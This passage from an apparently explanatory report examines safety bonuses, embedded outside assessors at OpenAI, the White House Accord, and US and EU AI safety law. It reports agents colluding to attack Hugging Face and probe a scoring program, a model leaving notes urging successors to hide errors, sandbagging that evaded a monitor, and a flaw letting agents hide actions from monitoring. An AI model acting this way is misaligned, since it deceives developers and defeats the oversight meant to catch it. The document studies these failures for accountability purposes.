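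Transocean was more open than most of these companies. Its original proxy statement disclosed the weight of safety in the bonus, both safety targets and both results. But it left out the scale for converting those results into payouts, so an outsider could not recompute the 115%. It also left out the severity points and the comparison between rigs, so shareholders could not see how little a disaster on one rig would affect the result.

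Other studies are more favourable. Caroline Flammer, Bryan Hong and Dylan Minor (2019) found that large US companies which tied executive pay to social and environmental goals later reduced their emissions, produced more environmental inventions and rose in market value. Shira Cohen and colleagues (2023) studied companies in many countries and also found better environmental and social results after companies tied pay to such goals, though not better financial performance.

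Companies that adopt these measures may already be planning to improve, so the pay may not have caused all of the gains. The findings also apply poorly to disasters. A company can measure its emissions every year, and every tonne it avoids is a benefit, but a year without a blowout gives little information about the risk of one.

### Ways to repair a safety bonus

A board can make the cancellation of bonuses automatic after a disaster. If Transocean's plan had required the committee to cancel the whole bonus after a death, Newman would have lost all of the roughly $473,000 that the formula gave him for 2010, instead of about $100,000. This rule would have removed the inconsistency between years, but it might not have changed behaviour much beforehand. In the example of the 130 rigs, doubling the risk of a blowout makes a disaster in a given year about 11 percentage points more likely. Under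 the rule, that would reduce Newman's expected bonus by only about $50,000, while the cash-flow part of the bonus could pay him as much as $830,000. To offset that, a board would also have to put shares at risk, and Newman's target share award for 2010 was $5.4 million.

Deferring the bonus gives hidden problems time to appear. With the same invented risks, a well-run fleet has a 68% chance of going three years without a blowout, and a badly run one has a 46% chance. A three-year record therefore distinguishes them better than a one-year record, but nearly half of the managers of badly run fleets would still collect the bonus. Deferral works better for faults that inspectors are likely to find within the period, such as missed maintenance or a safeguard that was never switched on.

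The US Government Accountability Office (2012) found little research on how safety bonuses affect reporting, but several experts it consulted thought that rewards for low injury rates could discourage it. Bonuses based on the number of reports would reverse the incentive to hide incidents, but they would also invite trivial or invented reports, such as the fake entries on the Deepwater Horizon. US aviation protects people who report instead of paying them for each report. Pilots can report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly.

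A company can also give the scoring to someone who gains nothing from the result. At Transocean, rig managers assigned the severity points. The bonus plan covered employees well below the top executives, so some managers may have been scoring incidents that affected their own pay. The directors on the compensation committee did not share in the bonus, but each received $260,000 a year in share units. An outside inspector paid a fixed fee would have less reason to be lenient.

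But an independent scorer does not help if it measures the wrong thing. Transocean told a congressional committee in May 2010 that the federal agency responsible for offshore safety had given the company one of its top safety awards in 2009. The agency had no stake in the executives' bonuses. Transocean also calculated its injury rate using standard industry guidelines, so an outside auditor could have confirmed the 0.74 without learning anything about the well. A better measure would have included process safety, for instance the share of critical pressure tests that an engineer from outside the rig had reviewed before work continued. Such a reviewer would have had a chance to stop the work on 20 April.

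## Outside assessors inside the laboratories

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside an AI laboratory, with access to internal models, data and staff. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to bring in such assessors, and OpenAI said it would do the same. By the end of the month, six companies had signed an agreement at the White House that includes outside checks. Embedded assessors can test claims that nobody can test from published scores, but what they may see and publish depends on the terms they negotiate with the company.

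### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which takes its name from the US government's new term for artificial intelligence. The two-page document has four layers of checks, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

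1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the controls and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor.

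The accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method, according to Business Standard, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. It is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, so a company that drops a check faces no legal penalty under it. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

Controls can work as intended without being adequate. Suppose a company designs a monitor to flag any attempt by a model to copy itself, and an auditor finds that it catches 99% of these attempts. The company has kept its promise, even if the monitor doesn't flag a model that deletes its own activity logs. The auditor would need permission to ask what else the monitor should detect in order to find that gap.

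### What internal records showed about the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. Testers who can only query a model see what it does in their own scenarios, but not how the company trained it or how it behaves in the company's own work. In TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, John Steidley of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gives the example of a model that does well on a test of whether it resists being shut down. He says only someone who can see the training data can tell whether the developer trained it to pass that test.

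OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research examine its internal records after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. METR reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

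A test score could not have revealed this. Suppose that 600 of the 1,200 agents had solved their task, but only because one agent found the solution and posted it for the other 599. The published success rate would be 50%, and readers would take it as the result of 1,200 separate attempts, although only one agent had found the solution itself. The agents were also interested in the scoring program, so reward hacking is possible too.

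The researchers had only six days on site, two at first and four more after two later invitations, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). If three people had each read one message or file a minute for eight hours on each of those days, they would have read 8,640, or about 12% of the total. The researchers therefore delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had much worse judgement than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The large counts are probably more reliable than the account of what the agents under investigation were trying to achieve, since motives are harder to establish than message counts.

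METR and Redwood Research also reviewed OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher, who had an escort on site and used devices that never left the building, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. With access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, they found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and a broad summary was made public in October.

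### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026. In the table below, a checkpoint is a saved version of a model from partway through training.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Access | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems, approved staff | Four months, with a team of six |
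| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its tests and monitors may have missed | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Not reported |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts, written safety arguments | Six weeks from early December |
| Goodfire | What models' internal activity shows about problems in training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Not reported |

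METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run. The choice of run is also reassuring, because a company could more easily get a flattering result if it could offer any run it liked. But OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the work is narrower than the survey of misalignment METR proposed in October. The two organisations have provisionally agreed on a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not yet agreed on its scope.

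Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will examine the tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* calls such tests "proxies" because nobody can put a model in every situation it might meet. It also reports that models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one might expect them to behave better when they knew they were being watched. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the scores remained useful for comparing models.

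An outsider would need records of real use to repeat that comparison. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists transcripts from training and test runs but none from customers' use. Transluce can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. They plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results inform OpenAI's release decisions, a topic that is not the stated subject of any of the 2026 assessments.

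Goodfire, which develops tools for reading models' internal activity, has a different role. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, but it will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this resembles contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The work may well make models safer, but an organisation that helps to correct a model's training is badly placed to judge whether the correction worked.

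### How Apollo makes a safety claim checkable

A developer's statement that its model is aligned is too broad to check. Apollo has replaced it with four narrower claims about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the mechanisms that keep it or its successors aligned and under control. Each is specific enough to indicate what evidence could prove it wrong.

| Claim | Evidence against it |
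|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Training records in which subversion raised the model's reward |
| Strong tests and simulated attacks do not draw out subversion | A test in which the model disables a monitor or hides its actions |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | A log of a single attempt in OpenAI's own work |
| Monitors would detect the reasoning behind subversion | Known examples that the monitors miss |

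To check the claim about training, Apollo could start with a behaviour OpenAI has already found. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol began, during training, to leave notes advising future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Apollo could test whether attempts with such notes earned higher rewards than attempts at the same task without them. If the average rewards were, for example, 0.62 with notes and 0.55 without, training would have pushed the model towards writing more of them. The attempts must be at the same task because the notes might be more common on easy tasks, where rewards are higher anyway. OpenAI has agreed to provide reasoning traces and rewards from training, which make this comparison possible.

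The claim about internal use is the strictest, because one confirmed attempt would refute it. Anthropic's "very low" rating for misalignment risk, by contrast, could survive several bad incidents. But an absence of recorded attempts means little unless the monitors work. If a monitor detects each attempt with probability *d*, and detections are independent, the chance that it misses all of *k* attempts is

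(1 − *d*)ᵏ.

If a monitor catches 90% of attempts and has flagged none, it has missed at most one at 95% confidence, because the chance of missing two is only 1%. OpenAI's monitor caught less than 11% of GPT-6 Astra's sandbagging when the company had told the model to hide it. At a detection rate of 11%, a monitor that flagged none could have missed as many as 25 attempts at the same confidence level. Apollo therefore needs a good estimate of the share of attempts the monitors catch before it can say much about internal use.

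Because the claim about tests uses the word "strong", someone has to judge how much effort is enough before a failure to draw out subversion counts as evidence. OpenAI has also restricted access to agreed claims, models and periods, so if Apollo confirms all four claims for one model, that will not show whether they hold for the next. The claims also do not cover other dangers, such as whether a model helps a person build a weapon.

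### What assessors may publish

Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on the other three claims. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to describe the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

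A stricter rule applies to statements by OpenAI's staff. Apollo can publish information from a conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it, which the agreement calls attestation, or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a weekend, Apollo can report the gap if it has the monitor's logs. Otherwise, it must ask OpenAI to confirm the statement. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

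The rule is defensible, because employees can be mistaken and a remark over lunch is poor evidence for a public accusation. But readers of the report would learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, and would not learn that a monitor had been off.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, subject to two restrictions. OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The second restriction could change what readers conclude. For example, if OpenAI's tests caught 90% of deceptive behaviour in a released model but only 50% in a newer internal one, Transluce could publish only the 90% figure, even though the internal model would be the better guide to the next release.

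Transluce will publish a list of what it asked to see and what OpenAI approved or declined. A complete version of its findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can take the matter to the company's executives and then to the committee.

OpenAI's protocols also cover disclosures of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, and periods for fixing problems before publication. A cooling-off period usually keeps someone from taking a job with a competitor for a set time. AI companies have worried that evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals, according to Reuters. OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for conflicts of interest. The public worries instead that an assessor who hopes for a job or more work at OpenAI may soften a report.

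OpenAI had asked as early as September for time to fix problems before findings are published, when it set out seven principles for outside assessors (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such a delay is standard in computer security because publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. It is harder to justify when the finding is that a test is misleading, because attackers can't exploit that in the same way and customers might want to know it before they start using a model.

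### The October dismissals

Assessors also depend on employees' willingness to talk to them. In October, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, said publicly that the company had punished them for speaking up about safety or working with outsiders. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood.

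KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports both sides' accounts. Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when, and gave him nothing in writing. Balesni said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much with outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for her work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

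OpenAI said that all three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo it shared with NPR, OpenAI said that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns and that it strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations, which included continued work with outside assessors. METR declined to comment.

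These accounts conflict, and neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter. OpenAI may have had good grounds that it cannot disclose for privacy reasons. Either way, an employee who doesn't know exactly what Korbak did wrong cannot tell which conversations with METR are safe, and the easiest way to avoid trouble is to say less. Clear written rules on what staff may tell assessors would reduce this problem.

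The November terms set some rules but give OpenAI considerable control. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest others. If an employee who is not on the list approaches Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee whom OpenAI has not approved therefore cannot discuss doubts about a test with Apollo in confidence.

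Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals expose the risks of the self-policing the accord relies on. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and so approaches the dispute from their side. Still, the accord depends on internal teams telling auditors and directors about problems, and those teams are less likely to report them if they fear for their jobs.

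### The September pledge and the November terms

On 12 September, Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies bring in embedded assessors and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever other companies did. The same day, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment and give evaluators "employee-like access".

Transluce says the access in its agreement "is not comparable" to that of an employee. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Those messages could show what staff thought of a test before anyone asked them to defend it. Mother Jones points out that METR had called in October for access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI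 over copyright, but the magazine quotes the published terms, which anyone can check.

Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to retreat from quietly. Balesni wrote that in the week he left, outside auditors were still negotiating with the company over small improvements in access, although Altman had promised far more.

OpenAI responds that this is a first phase. It told NPR that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said OpenAI was giving them deep access to the tools and models most important for checking key safety claims. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company also presents the programme as support for its commitments under the White House Accord.

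OpenAI may well be right about the accord, which asks only for an outside evaluator of its controls, but the September pledge was much broader. Mowshowitz welcomes the four assessments and considers the assessors credible, but concludes that the terms don't meet the pledge. He notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An assessor with an employee's access could, for example, compare the unpublished efficacy thresholds for GPT-6 Astra's safeguards with the results sent to the Safety Advisory Group. Readers could then learn whether the model had met OpenAI's own standard for release.

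Starting gradually makes some sense, because OpenAI has to protect its models from theft and a few weeks of limited access could reveal practical problems before more people arrive. The planned follow-up with Transluce also makes the description of a first phase more credible. But Altman didn't mention phases when he made his promise, and OpenAI has published no date by which assessors will have the access he described.

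In November, TecnoAndroid described OpenAI as apparently the first company to use embedded assessors. METR spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data for its November study of research speed, so that work must have begun by late August, before Amodei's pledge. The study is therefore evidence that Anthropic was willing to open its records, but not evidence of the new programme.

Outside reviews of several companies at once also predate the accord. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating developer gave METR its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR examined the companies as a whole and designed the review to be repeated regularly, independently of product launches. A review on that schedule can catch dangers in a model that a company uses internally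 but has not released. Participants could decide which non-public information METR disclosed.

Transluce's six weeks in OpenAI's new programme will run until at least mid-January 2027. Apollo's four months cannot end before mid-March, though the first of its two reports might appear earlier.

### Who pays, who sets the scope and who can block a finding

Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot. OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides the devices and workspace an assessor needs to work securely on site. Press accounts of the programme do not state whether the other three receive payment.

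An assessor can depend on a company for access as well as money. Access to the strongest models is scarce, and an organisation that studies them loses much of its value without it. The law requires companies to admit some auditors, but an embedded assessor can return only if the company agrees. Transluce will therefore need OpenAI's consent for its larger 2027 assessment a few weeks after finishing its first report. This gives Transluce a reason to soften that report, even if it never does. OpenAI could weaken the incentive by signing the agreement for the second assessment before it sees the first report.

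The scope of an assessment matters at least as much, because an assessor can answer a narrow question honestly and still leave the public with the wrong impression. OpenAI and each assessor agree on the scope, but OpenAI can refuse whatever it does not want examined. It is allowed to withhold information from Apollo because of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but not because the information is unfavourable. Apollo may find it hard to check the reason, since it hasn't seen the information.

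The power to cut findings varies considerably between agreements.

| Assessment | What the company may keep from the public | Whether the assessor may disclose this |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI's monitoring | All but a broad summary, with further redactions | Not the redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information and unconfirmed staff statements | Yes, with the effect on its conclusions |
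| Transluce at OpenAI | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models | Yes, if the restrictions affected its conclusions |
| METR's study of research speed at Anthropic | Non-public information | Yes, with the effect on its findings |

OpenAI's November terms are better in this respect than the summer terms because they let Apollo and Transluce tell readers when a restriction has weakened a report. They are also better than Anthropic's terms, which let Anthropic veto METR's lighter review of its misalignment rating. Readers who know that evidence is missing can at least give the conclusion less weight.

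None of the assessors can stop a release. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive Transluce's complete findings, is the body most likely to act on a finding that the public never sees. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, committee chair Zico Kolter has testified that the committee twice formally requested that a model be delayed and met no resistance. Its requests for more data also caused delays on other occasions. The group found this encouraging, but it doubts that OpenAI's nonprofit oversees the business as independently as it should, partly because of the events around the Hugging Face attack. The group also lacks details of when and why the committee used its powers, so the testimony does not show whether a safety metric prompted either request.

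## What the law requires of developers' safety claims

Outside assessors need an AI company's consent to enter its laboratory, but a law can compel the company to publish its test results or open its records. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the safety of the largest AI models, and the European Union also regulates these models. All of these laws largely let developers choose their own metrics. They differ more in who checks the results and in the penalties for false claims.

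The three state laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and place most of their duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. Some of the Illinois duties, including a yearly audit, start only in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Another law firm, DLA Piper (2026), finds the three laws very similar apart from that audit.

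### Who sets the threshold

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a safety policy of the kind OpenAI and Anthropic already had. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. SB 53 sets no threshold and names no test, so a company may rely on a score, a panel of experts or a written argument like Anthropic's.

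New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act covers the same list of subjects, but the final text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each one. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will have the power to make rules. The office may consider further publication requirements, so it could one day ask companies how many attempts a score is based on or how they chose a pass mark. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no comparable power.

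Under all three laws, the state can seek a fine from a large developer that breaks its own framework. This makes a voluntary framework legally binding, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep it vague. A promise to keep attackers' success rate "acceptably low" is much harder to break than a promise to keep it below 1%. OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" severe risks is closer to the vague kind.

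None of the three laws forbids releasing a model because it is too dangerous. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version has no such ban.

### Publishing results and announcing changes

When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can meet this requirement. The state laws do not require the summary to include the scoring rule, the number of attempts or an estimate of statistical uncertainty. A company might therefore comply by writing that it tested a model's knowledge of biological weapons and found it below the company's threshold.

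Illinois also requires the summaries to be in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims". This will make it easier to collect results from many companies, but the results will be no easier to compare if each company uses its own tests.

A company must publish the report only when it makes a model available to others. For models it uses internally, a large developer sends the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, normally every three months. California may therefore hold a summary of the risks of GPT-6.1 Astra, the model OpenAI reportedly shelved in September, but the public has no right to see it under the state's public records law.

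A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic's redefinition of its AI research threshold in April 2026 would presumably count as such a change. But the rule covers only the framework, so a company can replace a set of test questions or an AI grader without notice if the framework doesn't mention it. None of the three laws requires companies to restate earlier results.

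### False statements and fines

All three laws forbid a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from a developer's models or about how the developer manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks.

A risk is catastrophic under these laws if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping human control. The ban would cover a false claim that a model cannot help make a biological weapon. It probably would not cover false claims about how often hidden instructions trick a browsing agent into spending one user's money, or about how a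 chatbot treats people in crisis.

The ban does not apply to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. For example, a developer might announce that a biology filter covers all its traffic and later discover a gap like Anthropic's. If it did not know about the gap, it acted in good faith. Whether the statement was reasonable would depend on how carefully the developer had checked the filter, and a company that had never tested it would have a weak defence. A company sued by investors over a false fact in a prospectus has no such defence.

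California can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 averaged $1 million about every eight minutes. A lawsuit could still hurt a company more than the fine, by damaging its reputation or exposing internal records. Only the state's attorney general can sue for these fines, so a customer or rival who spots a false claim has to persuade that office to act.

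### Employees who report a false claim

A developer's employees are the people most likely to know that one of its safety claims is false. SB 53 protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. An evaluator with good reason to think that a system card misleads readers about catastrophic risk could report the card as a violation.

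If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous way to report concerns internally and share the reports with directors at least once a quarter, excluding any director accused in a report.

SB 53 does not list outside assessors among the people an employee can safely report to. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI dismissed in October, says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR. Other California laws might protect such a conversation, but an employee relying on SB 53 would be safer taking the concern to the attorney general.

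Illinois has whistleblower protections similar to California's and adds its emergency management agency to the list of those who can receive reports, but its law lacks California's rule on the burden of proof. The RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers.

### What an Illinois auditor would examine

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law firm Cooley (2026) sees it as part of a shift from companies reporting on their own compliance to independent verification.

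SB 315 requires an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section", and that section requires the company to write a framework, follow it and publish its results. The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The auditor's recommendations also concern how to ensure compliance. The law does not require the auditor to judge whether the framework is good enough, including whether its tests are valid, its thresholds are low enough and the remaining risk is acceptable.

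In a hypothetical framework, a company promises to test each model's knowledge of dangerous biology with ten attempts per question and to add safeguards if the score exceeds 60%. It reports a score of 55% and releases the model without the safeguards.

| What the auditor discovers | Must the report cover it? |
|---|---|
| Staff made five attempts per question, not ten | Yes, as a material deviation if it could affect the result |
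| The test records show a score of 65% | Yes, because the company broke its framework and published a false result |
| The manager responsible for the safeguards had no authority to require them | Yes, as a weakness in internal controls |
| With a hundred attempts per question, the model would score 70% | Not expressly |
| A model that scores 50% can already help an amateur build a weapon | Not expressly |
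| Staff had warned that the test no longer detects dangerous knowledge, but the company cited it as proof of safety | Probably, as a misleading statement |

The requirement in the last row gives auditors a way to assess the quality of a test. The ban on misleading statements is in the same section of the law, so an auditor who checks compliance with the whole section has to consider it. A company that publicly relies on a test its own staff consider worthless could fail the audit even if it ran the test exactly as promised. But the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith also applies, so a company that sincerely and reasonably trusts a poor test would probably pass.

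An audit of compliance would still be useful because it could reveal late tests, missing elicitation or a filter that did not cover all the traffic it should have. Anthropic itself disclosed all three kinds of problem, but the public cannot know how many similar problems other companies have not disclosed. However, an accurate figure may still measure the wrong thing, as with Transocean's injury rate.

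SB 315 gives the auditor stronger rights than most voluntary assessors have. The company must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. It can require the auditor to read sensitive material on site and take no copies. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the findings. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor, and can replace a strict one the next year.

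The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. It may remove trade secrets and information that could endanger security or public safety, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. It may also redact the copy it sends to the state. A poor report does not automatically lead to a fine, but the attorney general could use it as evidence for one.

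### Two Californian proposals for choosing the checker

Two California bills from 2025 addressed who is fit to check an AI company, but neither had become law by the end of that year.

SB 813 would let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Each body would propose its own approach to measuring and reducing risks, which would move the choice of metric from the developer to the certifier. Certification would be voluntary, but in its original form the bill gave developers a defence against lawsuits over injuries or property damage caused by a certified model. That defence would give developers a strong reason to accept outside standards, but it would also encourage them to look for the most lenient certifier. The system would therefore depend on the attorney general's willingness to withdraw approval from lax certifiers.

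AB 1405 would create a public register in which AI auditors must enrol before they carry out certain audits, and would let people report an auditor's misconduct to the state. The register could help a company or regulator avoid an auditor with a bad record, but it would not set a standard for the tests the auditor examines.

### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act (2024) goes further than the state laws because it regulates how developers test. It sets rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities or reach could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must evaluate such a model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, try to make it misbehave and document the results. It must also assess and reduce systemic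 risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

These duties are broad, and the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) supplies much of the detail. Companies can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, while Meta refused. A company that has not signed must show in another way that it meets the same legal duties.

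Under the code, developers still set the levels of risk they consider unacceptable, but they must define them in measurable terms and justify them. They must test with enough effort to match what a realistic attacker could do, and they must guard against models that deliberately underperform. By the time a model goes on the European market, the developer normally has to send a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. In it, the developer must explain why the risks are acceptable, what safety margin it has allowed and what would undermine its argument. Anthropic attempts something close to this in its risk reports, but under the code a regulator receives the argument and can question it.

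The developer must also include random samples of what the model was asked and how it answered in the relevant tests, which lets the AI Office check some of the scoring itself. If the developer later has reason to think its case for the model has become materially weaker, it must update the report. If it changes its safety framework, it must tell the AI Office how and why.

The code normally requires qualified, independent outsiders to evaluate the model as well. A developer can skip this step if the model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer searched early and failed to find a suitable evaluator. The second exception is understandable in a field with few evaluators, but a company could use it without searching very hard.

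The public sees much less than the AI Office does. The code requires developers to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. A system card available to American readers may therefore contain more than the code entitles European readers to see.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and require access to it, including its source code. It can also order a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. None of the three American states' AI safety laws allows such orders. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

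The Commission can fine a developer for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request. The AI Act has no equivalent of California's ban on misleading public statements about catastrophic risk, though EU consumer law forbids businesses from misleading consumers about their products.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, the day OpenAI announced its outside assessors, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and the business it oversees, OpenAI Group PBC. Bonta alleges that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and created a public nuisance, meaning a harm or danger to the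 whole community.

The title page of the complaint cites those two areas of law but not SB 53, perhaps partly because SB 53's definitions are narrow. Under SB 53, an incident is "critical" if it causes death, injury or catastrophic harm in specified ways. It can also be critical if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face caused no known injuries, so the state would probably have to prove both the deception and the increase in risk. The Unfair Competition Law doesn't require proof of either, and the state can show that a statement was fraudulent without proving that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone.

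The Unfair Competition claim rests partly on OpenAI's public statements about safety. According to the complaint, the company "assured the public" that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. The state alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped the test environment. The Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta calls the company's promises about safety and security deceptive. The nuisance claim is about OpenAI's conduct, so the state would not need to show that the company made a false statement.

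The introduction to the complaint challenges OpenAI's account of how it supervised its tests, but does not accuse the company of publishing a false test score. A court can check the company's account of its supervision against logs and staff messages. To judge a claim that a model is safe, it would have to weigh competing expert opinions.

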